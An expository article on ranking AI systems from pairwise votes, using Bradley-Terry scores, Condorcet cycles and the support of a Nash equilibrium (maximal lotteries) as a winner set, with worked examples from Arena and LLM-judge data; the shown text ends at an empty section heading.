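# Using the support of a Nash equilibrium as a set of winners when ranking AI systems

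## Background: pairwise votes, score rankings and zero-sum games

In pairwise evaluation, a judge sees two AI systems' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This suits tasks that have no answer key, such as writing or giving advice. Evaluators usually use the votes to rank the systems from best to worst. But the votes can form a cycle, in which most people prefer system A to system B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Any ranking of the three then puts some system above one that a majority prefers to it. One response from game theory is to treat the pairwise results as a game in which two players each pick a system, and to count as winners all the systems that an optimal strategy uses.

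### How an arena collects votes

The best-known collection of such votes belongs to Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any prompt, and two large language models, the programs behind chatbots, answer it side by side. The visitor then votes, continuing the conversation first if one round is not enough to decide, and sees the models' names only after voting. Chiang and colleagues asked for comparisons because they saw no easy way to get a large crowd to follow one grading scheme.

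The visitor has four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, and both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. On average, about 17% of votes were "both are bad", and for the same pair of models that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024. So voters became harder to please without changing their minds about which answer was better, which is a good reason to build evaluations on comparisons. However, we can't tell from a win whether the winning answer was any good.

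In January 2024 Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes. On 18 November 2026 Arena (2026) listed 9,191,536 votes on 422 text models. Those models make 88,831 possible pairs, so an even spread would give each pair only about 103 votes. The actual spread is uneven. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the list, and new and leading models may come up more often than the rest.

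Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats that its software converts into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these votes are biased toward the answer on the left and toward models from the same company as the model that handled the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrects for both biases when it computes the ranking.

### From votes to one list

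Arena's ranking rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had introduced it before them, as *Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (2025) notes. The model gives each system *i* a single number, its Bradley-Terry score $s_i$, and the difference between two scores fixes the chance that one system beats the other in a vote:

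$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Two models with equal scores each have an even chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring model a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Since only differences matter, Arena can multiply the scores by 400 and add 1,000, which puts them in the range of chess ratings without changing any prediction. In November 2026, the top two models on its text list, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 1,526 and 1,521, which gives Carbon a predicted win rate between 50% and 51%.

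Fitting the model means finding the scores under which the votes actually cast were most probable. At those scores a balance holds for every system. The number of wins that the scores predict equals the number of wins $W_i$ that the system really had:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\, P(i \text{ beats } j) = W_i$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of votes on the pair. If every pair has the same number of votes, each system faces the same opponents, apart from itself, equally often, and a higher score raises its predicted wins against all of them. The system with more total wins must therefore have the higher score, and systems with equal totals must tie. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves this, following a theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), and notes that it may fail when some pairs have more votes than others. Ranking by total wins is a voting rule called the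 Borda count, so Bradley-Terry scores give the same ranking as the Borda count when every pair has equally many votes.

Real arenas do not collect votes evenly across pairs of systems. Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair was drawn, to estimate the scores that even sampling would produce. To the extent that every pair is drawn, a system's average win rate against all the others is therefore also a fair guide to its rank in a real arena.

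The formula rests on the strong assumption that score differences add up, so any two results imply a third. If A wins 65% of its votes against B, and B wins 75% against C, the model predicts that A wins about 85% against C, but the actual votes may differ.

### Four systems and a hundred users

Take four systems, A, B, C and D, and 100 users, each with a firm order of preference:

- 40 users rank them A, B, D, C.
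- 35 users rank them B, D, C, A.
- 25 users rank them C, A, B, D.

Every user votes once on every pair, following their own order of preference, which makes 100 votes per pair and 600 in all. Between A and B, the groups of 40 and 25 vote for A and the group of 35 votes for B, so A wins 65–35. The table lists all six pairs. The margin is the share of votes that the first system wins minus the share it loses, a number between -1 and 1. The last column gives the share of votes that the fitted Bradley-Terry scores predict for the first system.

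| Pair | Votes | Margin | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 65–35 | 0.30 | 39% |
| B against C | 75–25 | 0.50 | 75% |
| C against A | 60–40 | 0.20 | 35% |
| A against D | 65–35 | 0.30 | 65% |
| B against D | 100–0 | 1.00 | 75% |
| D against C | 75–25 | 0.50 | 50% |

B wins 210 votes in total, A wins 170, and C and D win 110 each. The Bradley-Terry order is therefore B, then A, then C and D tied. If we set the scores of C and D to zero, the balance equations give scores of about 1.08 for B and 0.64 for A.

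B won every vote against D. If they were the only two systems, they would have no best-fitting scores, because no finite gap in scores makes a win certain. *Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* gives the condition for best-fitting scores to exist, which is that a chain of wins must lead from every system to every other. Here D has 35 wins over A, and A has 65 over B, so a chain runs from D back to B and the scores stay finite.

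This order conflicts with several of the votes. The top system loses to the second by 65–35, but the scores predict that it wins 61% of those votes. The second system loses 60–40 to one of the two at the bottom. C and D share last place, although three in four users prefer D to C. The tie also puts D, which every user ranks below B, level with C, which a majority prefers to A.

B is still a defensible choice. It wins 70% of its votes, more than any other system, and no user ranks it last. An evaluator who wants good average results against this particular field can follow the list. But B's lead over A depends largely on which systems are in the field, since 35 of the 40 votes in that lead come from B's larger win over D.

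When every pair has the same number of votes, the fit uses only each system's total wins, and very different votes can produce the same totals. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) gives an argument for this from Bühlmann and Huber (1963). Reversing one vote in each pair, going once around a three-way cycle, gives every system one win and takes one away, so no total changes. After 20 such rounds among A, B and C in the example, B beats A 55–45, C 55–45 and D 100–0, and there is no longer a cycle. After ten more, B beats A 65–35, A beats C 70–30 and C beats B 55–45, which is a cycle in the opposite direction. The Bradley-Terry scores are identical in all three cases, so they don't show whether the leading system beats every other system or loses to the runner-up.

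More votes would not solve this problem. Arena publishes a rank spread beside each model's rank, giving the best and worst place the model could hold given the confidence intervals of all the scores. This helps with sampling noise, which is a different problem. With a million users split in the same proportions, the rank spreads would narrow to first place for B and second for A, but A would still beat B by 65% to 35%.

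### The Condorcet paradox

A Condorcet winner is a system that beats every other system in pairwise majority votes. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about elections in 1785. The example has no Condorcet winner because every system loses to at least one other: A loses to C, B to A, C to B and D, and D to A and B.

Yet none of the 100 users has circular preferences, since each could rank A, B and C from best to worst. The cycle appears only when their votes are added up, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. It arises because a different majority decides each comparison. The groups of 40 and 25 put A over B, the groups of 40 and 35 put B over C, and the groups of 35 and 25 put C over A. A cycle in pooled votes can therefore arise because voters want different things, and is not evidence that they were careless or confused. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*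 (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points to considerable evidence that preferences over language models do form cycles.

Scores can also go wrong when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes three athletes in a five-event contest. One athlete beats each rival in most events and is therefore the Condorcet winner. Another beats only one rival in most events, yet Elo, the chess rating system built on the same kind of formula as Bradley-Terry, gives these two athletes the same rating.

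### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. Both players choose a move at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. If a win has a payoff of 1, a loss -1 and a draw 0, the two players' payoffs always sum to zero.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always makes the same move is easy to beat once the opponent notices. The player can avoid this by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each move, but some mixtures can still be exploited. If the player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25. Only the even mixture, a third on each move, cannot be exploited, because every reply to it earns zero on average.

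A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that neither can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. This zero-sum game is symmetric, meaning that both players have the same moves and would swap payoffs if they swapped places, so each player's average payoff at equilibrium is zero.

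The support of a mixed strategy is the set of moves to which it gives a probability above zero. The even mixture of rock, paper and scissors has all three moves in its support. Suppose someone adds a fourth move, twig, which loses to the other three. A player gains nothing by choosing twig, so the equilibrium doesn't change, and its support still contains only the three moves that beat one another in a circle. Elo ratings give rock, paper and scissors equal scores, as Lanctot and colleagues point out. They therefore predict an even chance in every match between two of these moves, although each of those matches has a certain winner.

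When such a game is used for evaluation, the moves are AI systems and the payoffs are margins. A player who picks A against an opponent's B receives 0.30, and the opponent receives -0.30. If there is a Condorcet winner, both players should pick it every time. The four-system example has no Condorcet winner, and the opponent can beat any system a player always picks, so the players have to mix.

The method produces the support, an unordered set of systems. Social choice theorists, who study voting rules, call a mixed strategy over the candidates a lottery, and an equilibrium strategy of the margin game a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed the idea in 1984. The winner set contains every system with a probability above zero in at least one maximal lottery. Khalaf and colleagues use an older name for this set, the bipartisan set.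 *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) also treats the equilibrium support as the set of winners that an evaluation should recover. If one system beats all the others, the set contains only that system. In the example, the set contains A, B and C, so C is a winner and D is not, even though the two tie on the Bradley-Terry list.

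## Building the payoff matrix from votes

The game needs one number for every pair of systems. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of votes in which system *i* beat system *j*. Khalaf and colleagues define the margin of *i* over *j* as

$$M_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij} - w_{ji}}{n_{ij}}, \qquad n_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji}$$

The win rate is half the margin plus one half, so A's margin of 0.30 over B in the four-system example stands for a win rate of 65%. The payoff matrix has a row for each system the first player can pick and a column for each system the opponent can pick:

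| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.30 | -0.20 | 0.30 |
| **B** | -0.30 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **C** | 0.20 | -0.50 | 0 | -0.50 |
| **D** | -0.30 | -1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

Swapping *i* and *j* reverses the sign of the numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged, so $M_{ji} = -M_{ij}$, and every system has a margin of zero against itself. A matrix with this property is called skew-symmetric, and it makes the game zero-sum and symmetric. Any lottery averages zero against itself, because the payoff when *i* meets *j* cancels the payoff when *j* meets *i*. An opponent can therefore hold any player to an average of zero by copying their lottery, so the most a lottery can guarantee is an average of at least zero.

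Real votes include ties, thinly covered pairs and pairs that never met. The way an evaluator handles them can change which systems win.

### Ties and "both are bad" votes

Ties made up 18.7% of the Arena votes that Chen and colleagues studied, and ties and "both are bad" votes together made up more than a third. The formula above leaves out both kinds of vote. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* instead scores a tie as 0 and keeps it in the average. For a pair with 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties, the margin is 0.20 if ties are left out and 0.10 if they are scored as 0.

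If every pair had the same share of ties, counting them would shrink all margins by the same factor and leave the optimal lotteries unchanged. But tie shares can differ between pairs. Suppose voters in the example also cast 150 ties each on A against D and B against D. Without the ties, B and D have identical results against A and C, and B beats D every time, so a player has no reason to pick D. Counting the ties cuts A's margin over D from 0.30 to 0.12, and B's margin over D from 1.00 to 0.40. D now does better against A than B does, and the winner set changes from A, B and C to A, C and D, even though B has never lost a vote to D.

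Keeping ties is the better default if a tie means that the voter found the answers equally good. The margin then estimates how the next vote will go among all voters, while dropping ties limits the estimate to voters who saw a difference. Keeping ties also matches the usual practice in ratings. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) describes how arena rating systems score a draw as half a win, which lowers the higher-rated model's rating and raises the lower-rated model's.

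Some voting theorists measure the strength of a majority only by the number of votes on the winning side. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (2025) points out that this is not a margin-based measure. With ties, the two measures can rank two victories differently. A 40–30 win with 30 ties has more winning votes than a 35–5 win with 60 ties, but a much smaller margin.

It seems better to leave "both are bad" votes out of the margin and publish their share separately. Chen and colleagues interpret such a vote as a sign that neither answer reached the voter's threshold. The voter may still have preferred one of the two, so a score of 0 would record a tie that the voter didn't declare. These votes also became more common over time, so counting them as ties would shrink the margins of pairs that met later, even if voters' preferences between the answers had not changed.

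### Pairs with few votes

A margin based on one vote is always 1 or -1. Without a correction, a system that won its only vote against an opponent gets a higher payoff than one that won 75 out of 100.

Khalaf and colleagues faced thin data of this kind. They used a public release of about 136,000 Arena votes on 53 models from April to July 2025, and kept 23 models so that most pairs would have enough votes. This left 37,109 votes in the four most common prompt languages, or about 147 for each of the 253 pairs. Only 2,565 of those votes came from Chinese prompts, about ten per pair.

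They therefore added a smoothing constant of 1. If one imaginary vote goes to each side of a pair, the margin becomes

$$M_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij} - w_{ji}}{n_{ij} + 2}$$

After smoothing, a 1–0 result has a margin of 0.33, a 5–0 result 0.71 and a 100–0 result 0.98. Smoothing never changes which system is ahead, and if all pairs have the same number of votes, it shrinks all margins by the same factor and doesn't change the winner set. It doesn't measure sampling error, so we still don't know whether a new sample of votes would give the same winner set.

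Lanctot and colleagues use the raw count of wins minus losses as the payoff, without dividing by the number of votes, so a pair that met more often carries more weight. Among the weaker models in a set of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, they found a cycle in which gpt4all-13b-snoozy beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B by 2 votes, RWKV beat chatglm-6b by 20, and chatglm beat gpt4all by 2. The maximal lottery gives gpt4all a probability of 83% because the gap between the other two is so large. We can't tell from these margins alone whether RWKV beat chatglm decisively or the two met often.

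Raw counts have the advantage of giving little weight to a 1–0 result, and they are harmless when every pair has the same number of votes. But when some pairs get more votes than others, raw counts can change the winners. If A and B in the example met three times as often, with A still winning 65% of the votes, A's lead over B would grow from 30 votes to 90, while its lead over D would stay at 30. D would again replace B in the winner set. Vote shares with some smoothing avoid this problem.

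### Pairs that never met

Khalaf and colleagues define the margin of a pair with no votes as 0. Smoothing gives the same result, since the formula becomes zero divided by two. But a pair whose votes split 500–500 also has a margin of 0, so the matrix does not distinguish pairs with no evidence from pairs with strong evidence of equality.

A system can enter the winner set with few or no votes. Suppose the example includes a fifth system, E, whose only vote is a win against D. E's payoff is positive against D and zero against A, B and C, so a player who always picks E never averages below zero. Always picking E is therefore a maximal lottery, and E is in the winner set even though it has never faced A, B or C. A system with no votes at all would also be a winner, since its row would contain only zeros.

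The old maximal lottery gives A a probability of 50%, B 20% and C 30%. It remains optimal because it breaks even against E, and any mixture of it with E is also optimal. A program that solves the game may therefore return E with any probability from 0 to 1. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) proves that sets of voter preferences with more than one maximal lottery are negligibly rare, but filling gaps in the matrix with zeros can easily produce several. Bradley-Terry scores at least make the gap visible, because E has never lost and so no finite score fits its record best.

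E belongs among the winners if it would beat the old lottery on average. If it would lose on average, it drops out and A, B and C remain. Votes comparing E with A would be the most useful, since A has half the probability in that lottery. If E drew with B and C, a 52–48 loss to A would be enough to remove it.

Missing pairs are common in large arenas. A model needs 1,000 votes to join Arena's list, which averages about 2.4 votes for each of its 421 opponents. If each vote's opponent were drawn at random with equal probability, the model would never meet roughly 40 of them. Lanctot and colleagues used records of the board game Diplomacy for a different test. Those records cover 31,049 seven-player games among 52,958 people. Each game compares 21 pairs of players, so at least 99.95% of all possible pairs never met.

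The safest way to handle missing comparisons is to leave a system out until it has been compared with the leading systems. Khalaf and colleagues did something similar when they cut their list from 53 models to 23, so their winner set doesn't cover the other 30. An evaluator could also fill in the missing win rates with those that Bradley-Terry scores predict, but this assumes that score differences add up, which nobody has tested for those pairs. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* estimates margins separately for each prompt and corrects for which comparisons voters saw.

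If E has to stay in the game, the evaluator can solve it twice, once with the unknown margins set to -1 and once with them set to 1. E is not a winner in the first case and is the only winner in the second, so its status is undecided.

### Sign, margin or log-odds

The margin is not the only possible payoff. The simplest alternative is the sign of the majority, which is 1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, whatever the size of the majority. Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton introduced the bipartisan set in 1993 for games of this kind. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, use the log-odds of winning instead, as part of a method called Nash averaging:

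$$A_{ij} = \log \frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}}$$

In this formula, $p_{ij}$ is the share of votes that *i* wins against *j*. All three payoffs are positive for a majority win and negative for a majority loss. A Condorcet winner, meaning a system that beats all the others, is therefore the only winner under all three. The payoffs can produce different winners only when no such system exists.

The table compares the payoffs on three sets of votes. The first is the original example. In the second, D loses more narrowly, by 53–47 to A and 60–40 to B. In the third, D loses 52–48 to A and 98–2 to B, but beats C 90–10. All other results stay the same, and each pair has the same winner in all three sets. The log-odds include one added vote on each side, because a 100–0 result would otherwise have an infinite payoff.

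| Payoff | Original votes | D loses narrowly to A and B | D loses narrowly to A, heavily to B, and beats C 90–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | A 33%, B 33%, C 33% | A 33%, B 33%, C 33% | A 33%, B 33%, C 33% |
| Margin | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | A 66%, C 8%, D 26% | A 77%, C 4%, D 19% |
| Log-odds | A 52%, B 19%, C 29% | A 68%, C 7%, D 25% | A 52%, B 19%, C 29% |

On the original votes, all three payoffs make A, B and C the winners, with different probabilities. On the second set, D replaces B under the margin and the log-odds, but not under the sign, because the sign ignores how close D came to beating A. On the third set, B returns under the log-odds because they give far more weight to B's 98–2 win over D than the margin does.

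Dropping ties, smoothing and uneven numbers of votes do not affect the sign, since none of these changes which system has the majority. The sign suits an evaluator who cares only about what most voters prefer. However, it treats a 51–49 result the same as a 100–0 result, and when a pair is almost even, a few votes can move the payoff from -1 to 1.

When margins are the payoffs, the payoff between two lotteries is the average vote margin between a system drawn from one and a system drawn from the other. Margins also work well when groups of voters are combined. Suppose a lottery has an average margin of at least zero against every system among English-speaking voters, and also among Spanish-speaking voters. If every pair of systems has the same mix of the two groups, the pooled margins are weighted averages of the groups' margins, so the lottery's average margin can't fall below zero in the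 pooled data either. The argument fails for signs and log-odds, because the payoff for the pooled votes is not an average of the groups' payoffs. According to Lanctot and colleagues, maximal lotteries are the only voting method that combines this property with a strong guarantee that near-copies of a system do not distort the result.

Log-odds fit naturally with ratings because, if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference between the two systems' scores. Balduzzi and colleagues show that a single score per system can explain the win rates only if the log-odds around every group of three systems add up to zero. Any other total means the win rates have a cyclic component. Raising a win rate from 98% to 99% increases the log-odds about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. This makes sense if each loss is a serious failure, because the rise to 99%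 halves the number of failures. In crowd votes, though, that percentage point may come from a few careless clicks.

A cycle among three Go programs shows how much the optimal lottery can depend on a 100% win rate. In data that Balduzzi and colleagues cite, a version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network in 70% of games. The policy version beat an older program, Zen, in 100% of games, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. With margins as payoffs, the optimal lottery gives the value version a probability of 62.5%. With log-odds, the evaluator must replace the 100% with a lower figure, because its log-odds are infinite. The value version gets 79% if the evaluator enters 99%, and 85% with 99.9%. Its probability approaches 100% as the entry does, even though Zen beats it in most games.

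For human votes, the margin is the best default because it uses the size of each majority without letting a near-perfect record dominate the rest. Solving the game with signs as well is a useful check. If the winners differ, as they do on the second and third sets of votes, then whether some systems win depends on the size of majorities, and therefore on how the evaluator handled ties and uneven counts.

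### Who counts as a voter

The formula gives every vote the same weight, so people who vote more often have more influence. If one of the 25 users who rank C first in the four-system example had voted 52 times on every pair instead of once, C would beat B 76–75, D 76–75 and A 111–40. C would be the Condorcet winner and the only member of the winner set, even though 75 of the 100 users prefer both B and D to it.

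An evaluator can prevent this by averaging each user's votes on a pair into one vote before building the matrix, so the 52 votes would count as one. This requires a record of who cast each vote. The Arena release that Khalaf and colleagues used is anonymous, and they could group votes only by the language of the prompt.

Common kinds of prompts gain weight in the same way. English prompts account for 71% of the votes in the Arena data, so the pooled matrix mostly describes English-language use. Between o4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, voters with English prompts preferred o4 Mini, while those with Chinese, Polish and Russian prompts preferred Gemini. English supplied 115 of the 164 votes on this pair, or 70%. Counting each language as one voter would reduce English's weight to 25%, but the ten Chinese votes would count as much as the 115 English ones. Giving small groups equal weight also makes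 the result more sensitive to chance.

When every system answers the same set of prompts, the evaluator can treat each prompt as a voter. In an open arena, where users write their own prompts, most prompts may produce only one vote. Counting prompts is then nearly the same as counting votes, unless the evaluator first groups similar prompts.

Voting-as-Evaluation, a framework by Lanctot and colleagues, treats each task as a voter. Each task ranks the systems by its own measure, such as accuracy or points in a game, and the margin counts how many tasks put one system above another. Evaluators can therefore combine measures that have no common scale. In one application, the voters are 54 Atari games and the candidates are eight game-playing programs. If a system has no score on a task, that task does not rank it, so evaluators don't have to invent a value.

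Counting votes discards the size of a win. A system that scores one point higher on five of eight tasks beats a rival that scores 40 points higher on the other three. Ties also matter more when there are few voters. Lanctot and colleagues break ties in scores at random, and with eight tasks, the two possible results of one tie-break give margins that differ by 0.25. Scoring the tie as 0 would avoid this.

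Treating tasks as voters also raises the question of how many votes each subject should have, since ten similar arithmetic tests give arithmetic ten votes. Balduzzi and colleagues want copies of a task to make no difference to an evaluation. Lanctot and colleagues object that evaluators could then not give important tasks more weight. They applied such weights to data from HELM, a Stanford benchmark, with eight kinds of measure as the voters. With equal weights, text-davinci-002 lost to no other model. When they counted toxicity five times, and bias and fairness three times each, there was no longer a Condorcet winner, and YaLM came first under seven of nine voting methods.

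The models' scores were the same in both cases. An evaluator who publishes a winner set should therefore say who the voters are and how much weight each one has, preferably choosing the weights before seeing which systems benefit.

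## Testing whether the votes contain cycles

Once the payoff matrix is ready, the next step is to look for a system that beats all the others. If there is one, it is the only winner and the game does not need to be solved. If there is none, and no pair is exactly tied, every system loses to at least one other, so the votes must contain a cycle. This is because a path that moves from each system to one that beats it can always continue, and with a finite number of systems it must eventually return to one it has already passed.

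Not every cycle changes the winner set, though, and some cycles come from chance.

### What a cycle does and does not change

No ranking can agree with every majority in a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if no pair is tied and the votes contain no cycles, some set of scores puts the winner of every pair above the loser. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that predict preferences from Bradley-Terry scores did no better than random guessing on cyclic preferences.

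A cycle enlarges the winner set only when it involves the leaders. A Condorcet winner loses to nobody, so it can't be part of a cycle, and it remains the only winner even if there is a cycle below it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three of four answers form a cycle, with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, and the fourth beats them 53–47, 52–48 and 51–49. The fourth answer is the only winner, even though its wins are narrow.

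A system can be in a cycle without being in the winner set, even when there is no Condorcet winner. In the four-system example, D is in a cycle because A beats D, D beats C and C beats A, but D is not in the winner set.

Cycles can also appear by chance. Suppose three systems are equally good, different people vote on each pair, and each pair has an odd number of votes. Each majority is then equally likely to go either way. Two of the eight possible sets of three majorities are cycles, so we should expect a quarter of such triples to form cycles even without any systematic conflict in people's preferences. Among 23 equally good models, that would be about 440 of the 1,771 triples.

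Bradley-Terry scores can also fit badly when the votes contain no cycle. In another example from Liu and colleagues, two voters rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z, and three rank them Z, X, Y. Z beats both rivals 3–2, so it is the Condorcet winner. But X beats Y 5–0, which gives X seven wins in total to Z's six, so X has the highest Bradley-Terry score. The scores imply a 58% win rate for X against Z, but X won 40% of those votes. An evaluator therefore has to test for cycles directly, because a bad fit is not evidence of one.

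### A test procedure

1. **Look for a Condorcet winner.** Its row in the payoff matrix is positive everywhere except against itself. The system with the highest score is a good place to start. If it beats everyone, the score ranking and the game agree on the winner.

2. **If there is none, list the triples that cycle among the leaders.** Triples are enough, because every longer cycle contains one. Take a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and a chain of wins leads from C back to A. If C beats A, these three form a cycle. If A beats C, leaving out B gives a shorter cycle, and the argument repeats until three systems remain.

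3. **Check every majority in those triples against its number of votes.** A cycle is only as reliable as its weakest majority.

For the second step, the evaluator needs to find the leaders, the smallest group of systems in which every member beats every system outside it. Voting theorists call this group the Smith set. The evaluator starts with the system that beats the most opponents, then keeps adding every system that beats or ties with a member of the group until there are none left to add. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, no optimal lottery includes a system outside this group. The group can be larger than the winner set, as in the four-system example, where it contains all four systems.

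The number of cyclic triples follows from a simple count. Without ties, every triple that is not a cycle has exactly one system that beats the other two. If system *i* beats $b_i$ opponents in a field of $n$, then

$$\text{cyclic triples} = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{b_i}{2}$$

In the example, A and B each beat two opponents, and C and D each beat one. Subtracting one triple for A and one for B from the four possible triples leaves two cycles, A–B–C and A–D–C.

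The third step uses the lead in each pair, meaning wins minus losses. If voters were evenly split, the lead would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n_{ij}}$, where $n_{ij}$ is the number of votes, so a lead below about $2\sqrt{n_{ij}}$ is compatible with an even split. With 100 votes, the threshold is about 20. A's lead of 30 over B and B's lead of 50 over C are well above it, but C's lead over A is exactly 20. If the 100 users are a sample from a larger population, that 60–40 result could be a fluke. The three-member winner set depends on it, because it is A's only loss and A would otherwise be the Condorcet winner.

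The threshold for a clear majority should be higher when the evaluator searches many pairs for cycles. The 23 models that Khalaf and colleagues kept had about 147 votes per pair on average. With that many votes, 86–61 would be a clear majority for a pair chosen in advance, but a standard correction for looking at all 253 pairs raises the threshold to about 97–50.

### Human votes on AI systems

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) found a Condorcet winner in all seven sets of pairwise votes they checked in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*. They checked because their method for finding the best model assumes that one exists. Four sets come from Arena's leaderboards and one from early Chatbot Arena conversations. TigerLab, a research group, released the other two, which are votes on generated videos and images.

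| Votes | Condorcet winner | Majorities that break the order |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Llama 4 Maverick | none |
| Arena, search | PPL Reasoning Pro | none |
| Arena, vision | Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp | Gemini 2.0 Flash beats Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beats Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Arena, images | model A (name withheld) | B beats D, D beats C, C beats B |
| Early Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 | RWKV-4-Raven-14B beats chatglm-6b, which beats gpt4all-13b-snoozy, which beats RWKV |
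| TigerLab, video | StableVideoDiffusion | AnimateDiff beats VideoCrafter2, which beats T2VTurbo, but AnimateDiff does not beat T2VTurbo |
| TigerLab, images | PlayGroundV2.5 | none |

The cycles all lie below the winner, and the known majorities in them are narrow. In Arena's image votes, B beats D 52–48, D beats C 52–48 and C beats B 51–49. It takes about 2,400 votes to distinguish a 52–48 split from an even one, and about 9,600 for 51–49. Model A, the winner, gets between 60% and 74% of the votes against each rival, and it takes only about 100 votes to confirm a 60% win rate.

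The cycle that Lanctot and colleagues found in the early Chatbot Arena data has leads of 2, 20 and 2 votes. If one voter had chosen gpt4all over chatglm instead of the reverse, that pair would be tied and the cycle would disappear. The cycle is therefore not evidence that people's preferences among the three models are cyclical.

The seven winners are less conclusive than they look, because Gharat and colleagues did not test complete leaderboards. In the four Arena sets they kept only models with known prices, and in the other three only models that had all been compared with one another at least once. A Condorcet winner among the remaining models may lose to one that was left out. A Condorcet winner can also arise by chance when there are few models. If all five models in the Arena text set were equally good and each majority were a coin toss, there would be a 31% chance that one of them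 beat the other four. For the eight image models, the chance of a Condorcet winner would be 6%.

Gharat and colleagues also tested a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C by at least the larger of those two margins. Bradley-Terry scores always meet this condition, because score differences add up. The condition fails in all seven sets, including the three without cycles. In Arena's text votes, for example, Llama 4 Maverick beats DeepSeek R1, and R1 beats DeepSeek V3, but Maverick's margin over V3 is too small. Some of these failures must be sampling error, since small random shifts in the margins can break the condition. The failures suggest that a single score per system is often a poor description of the votes, but they are not a reason to expect several winners.

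### Votes cast by language models

Many evaluators replace human voters with a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. The Condorcet paradox requires voters who disagree, so a cycle in the verdicts of a single model means instead that those verdicts are inconsistent with each other.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often an LLM judge's verdicts are non-transitive. They used the instructions of AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, and had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare the answers of three models at a time. Each judge saw every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on the three models, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 20.9% to 22.9%.

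Most of these cases are not cycles. Xu and colleagues treated a preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and they counted verdicts as inconsistent if, for instance, A beat B while C tied with both. Without the tie rule, the rates fall to 0.2–2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.2–2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The order of the answers explains much of the inconsistency. Changing the order reversed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders instead of picking one at random reduced inconsistent cases by 17% to 44%. In a test on three closely matched models, asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering made its verdicts depend less on order, but the number of inconsistent instructions rose from 68 to 153.

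When Xu and colleagues pooled GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycle among 20 models (1,140 triples). With only one call per pair, in random order, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, Yi beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude beat Qwen. An evaluator who finds a cycle in a language model's votes should therefore repeat the comparisons in both orders before solving the game.

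The pooled verdicts still did not fit a single score per model. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so Bradley-Terry scores would predict that GPT-4-Turbo also won 68% against Claude, but it won 72%. Such gaps affect rankings that compare every model with one fixed opponent. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as that opponent, only 20% of the models had the same place in all 20 rankings.

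### Metrics as voters

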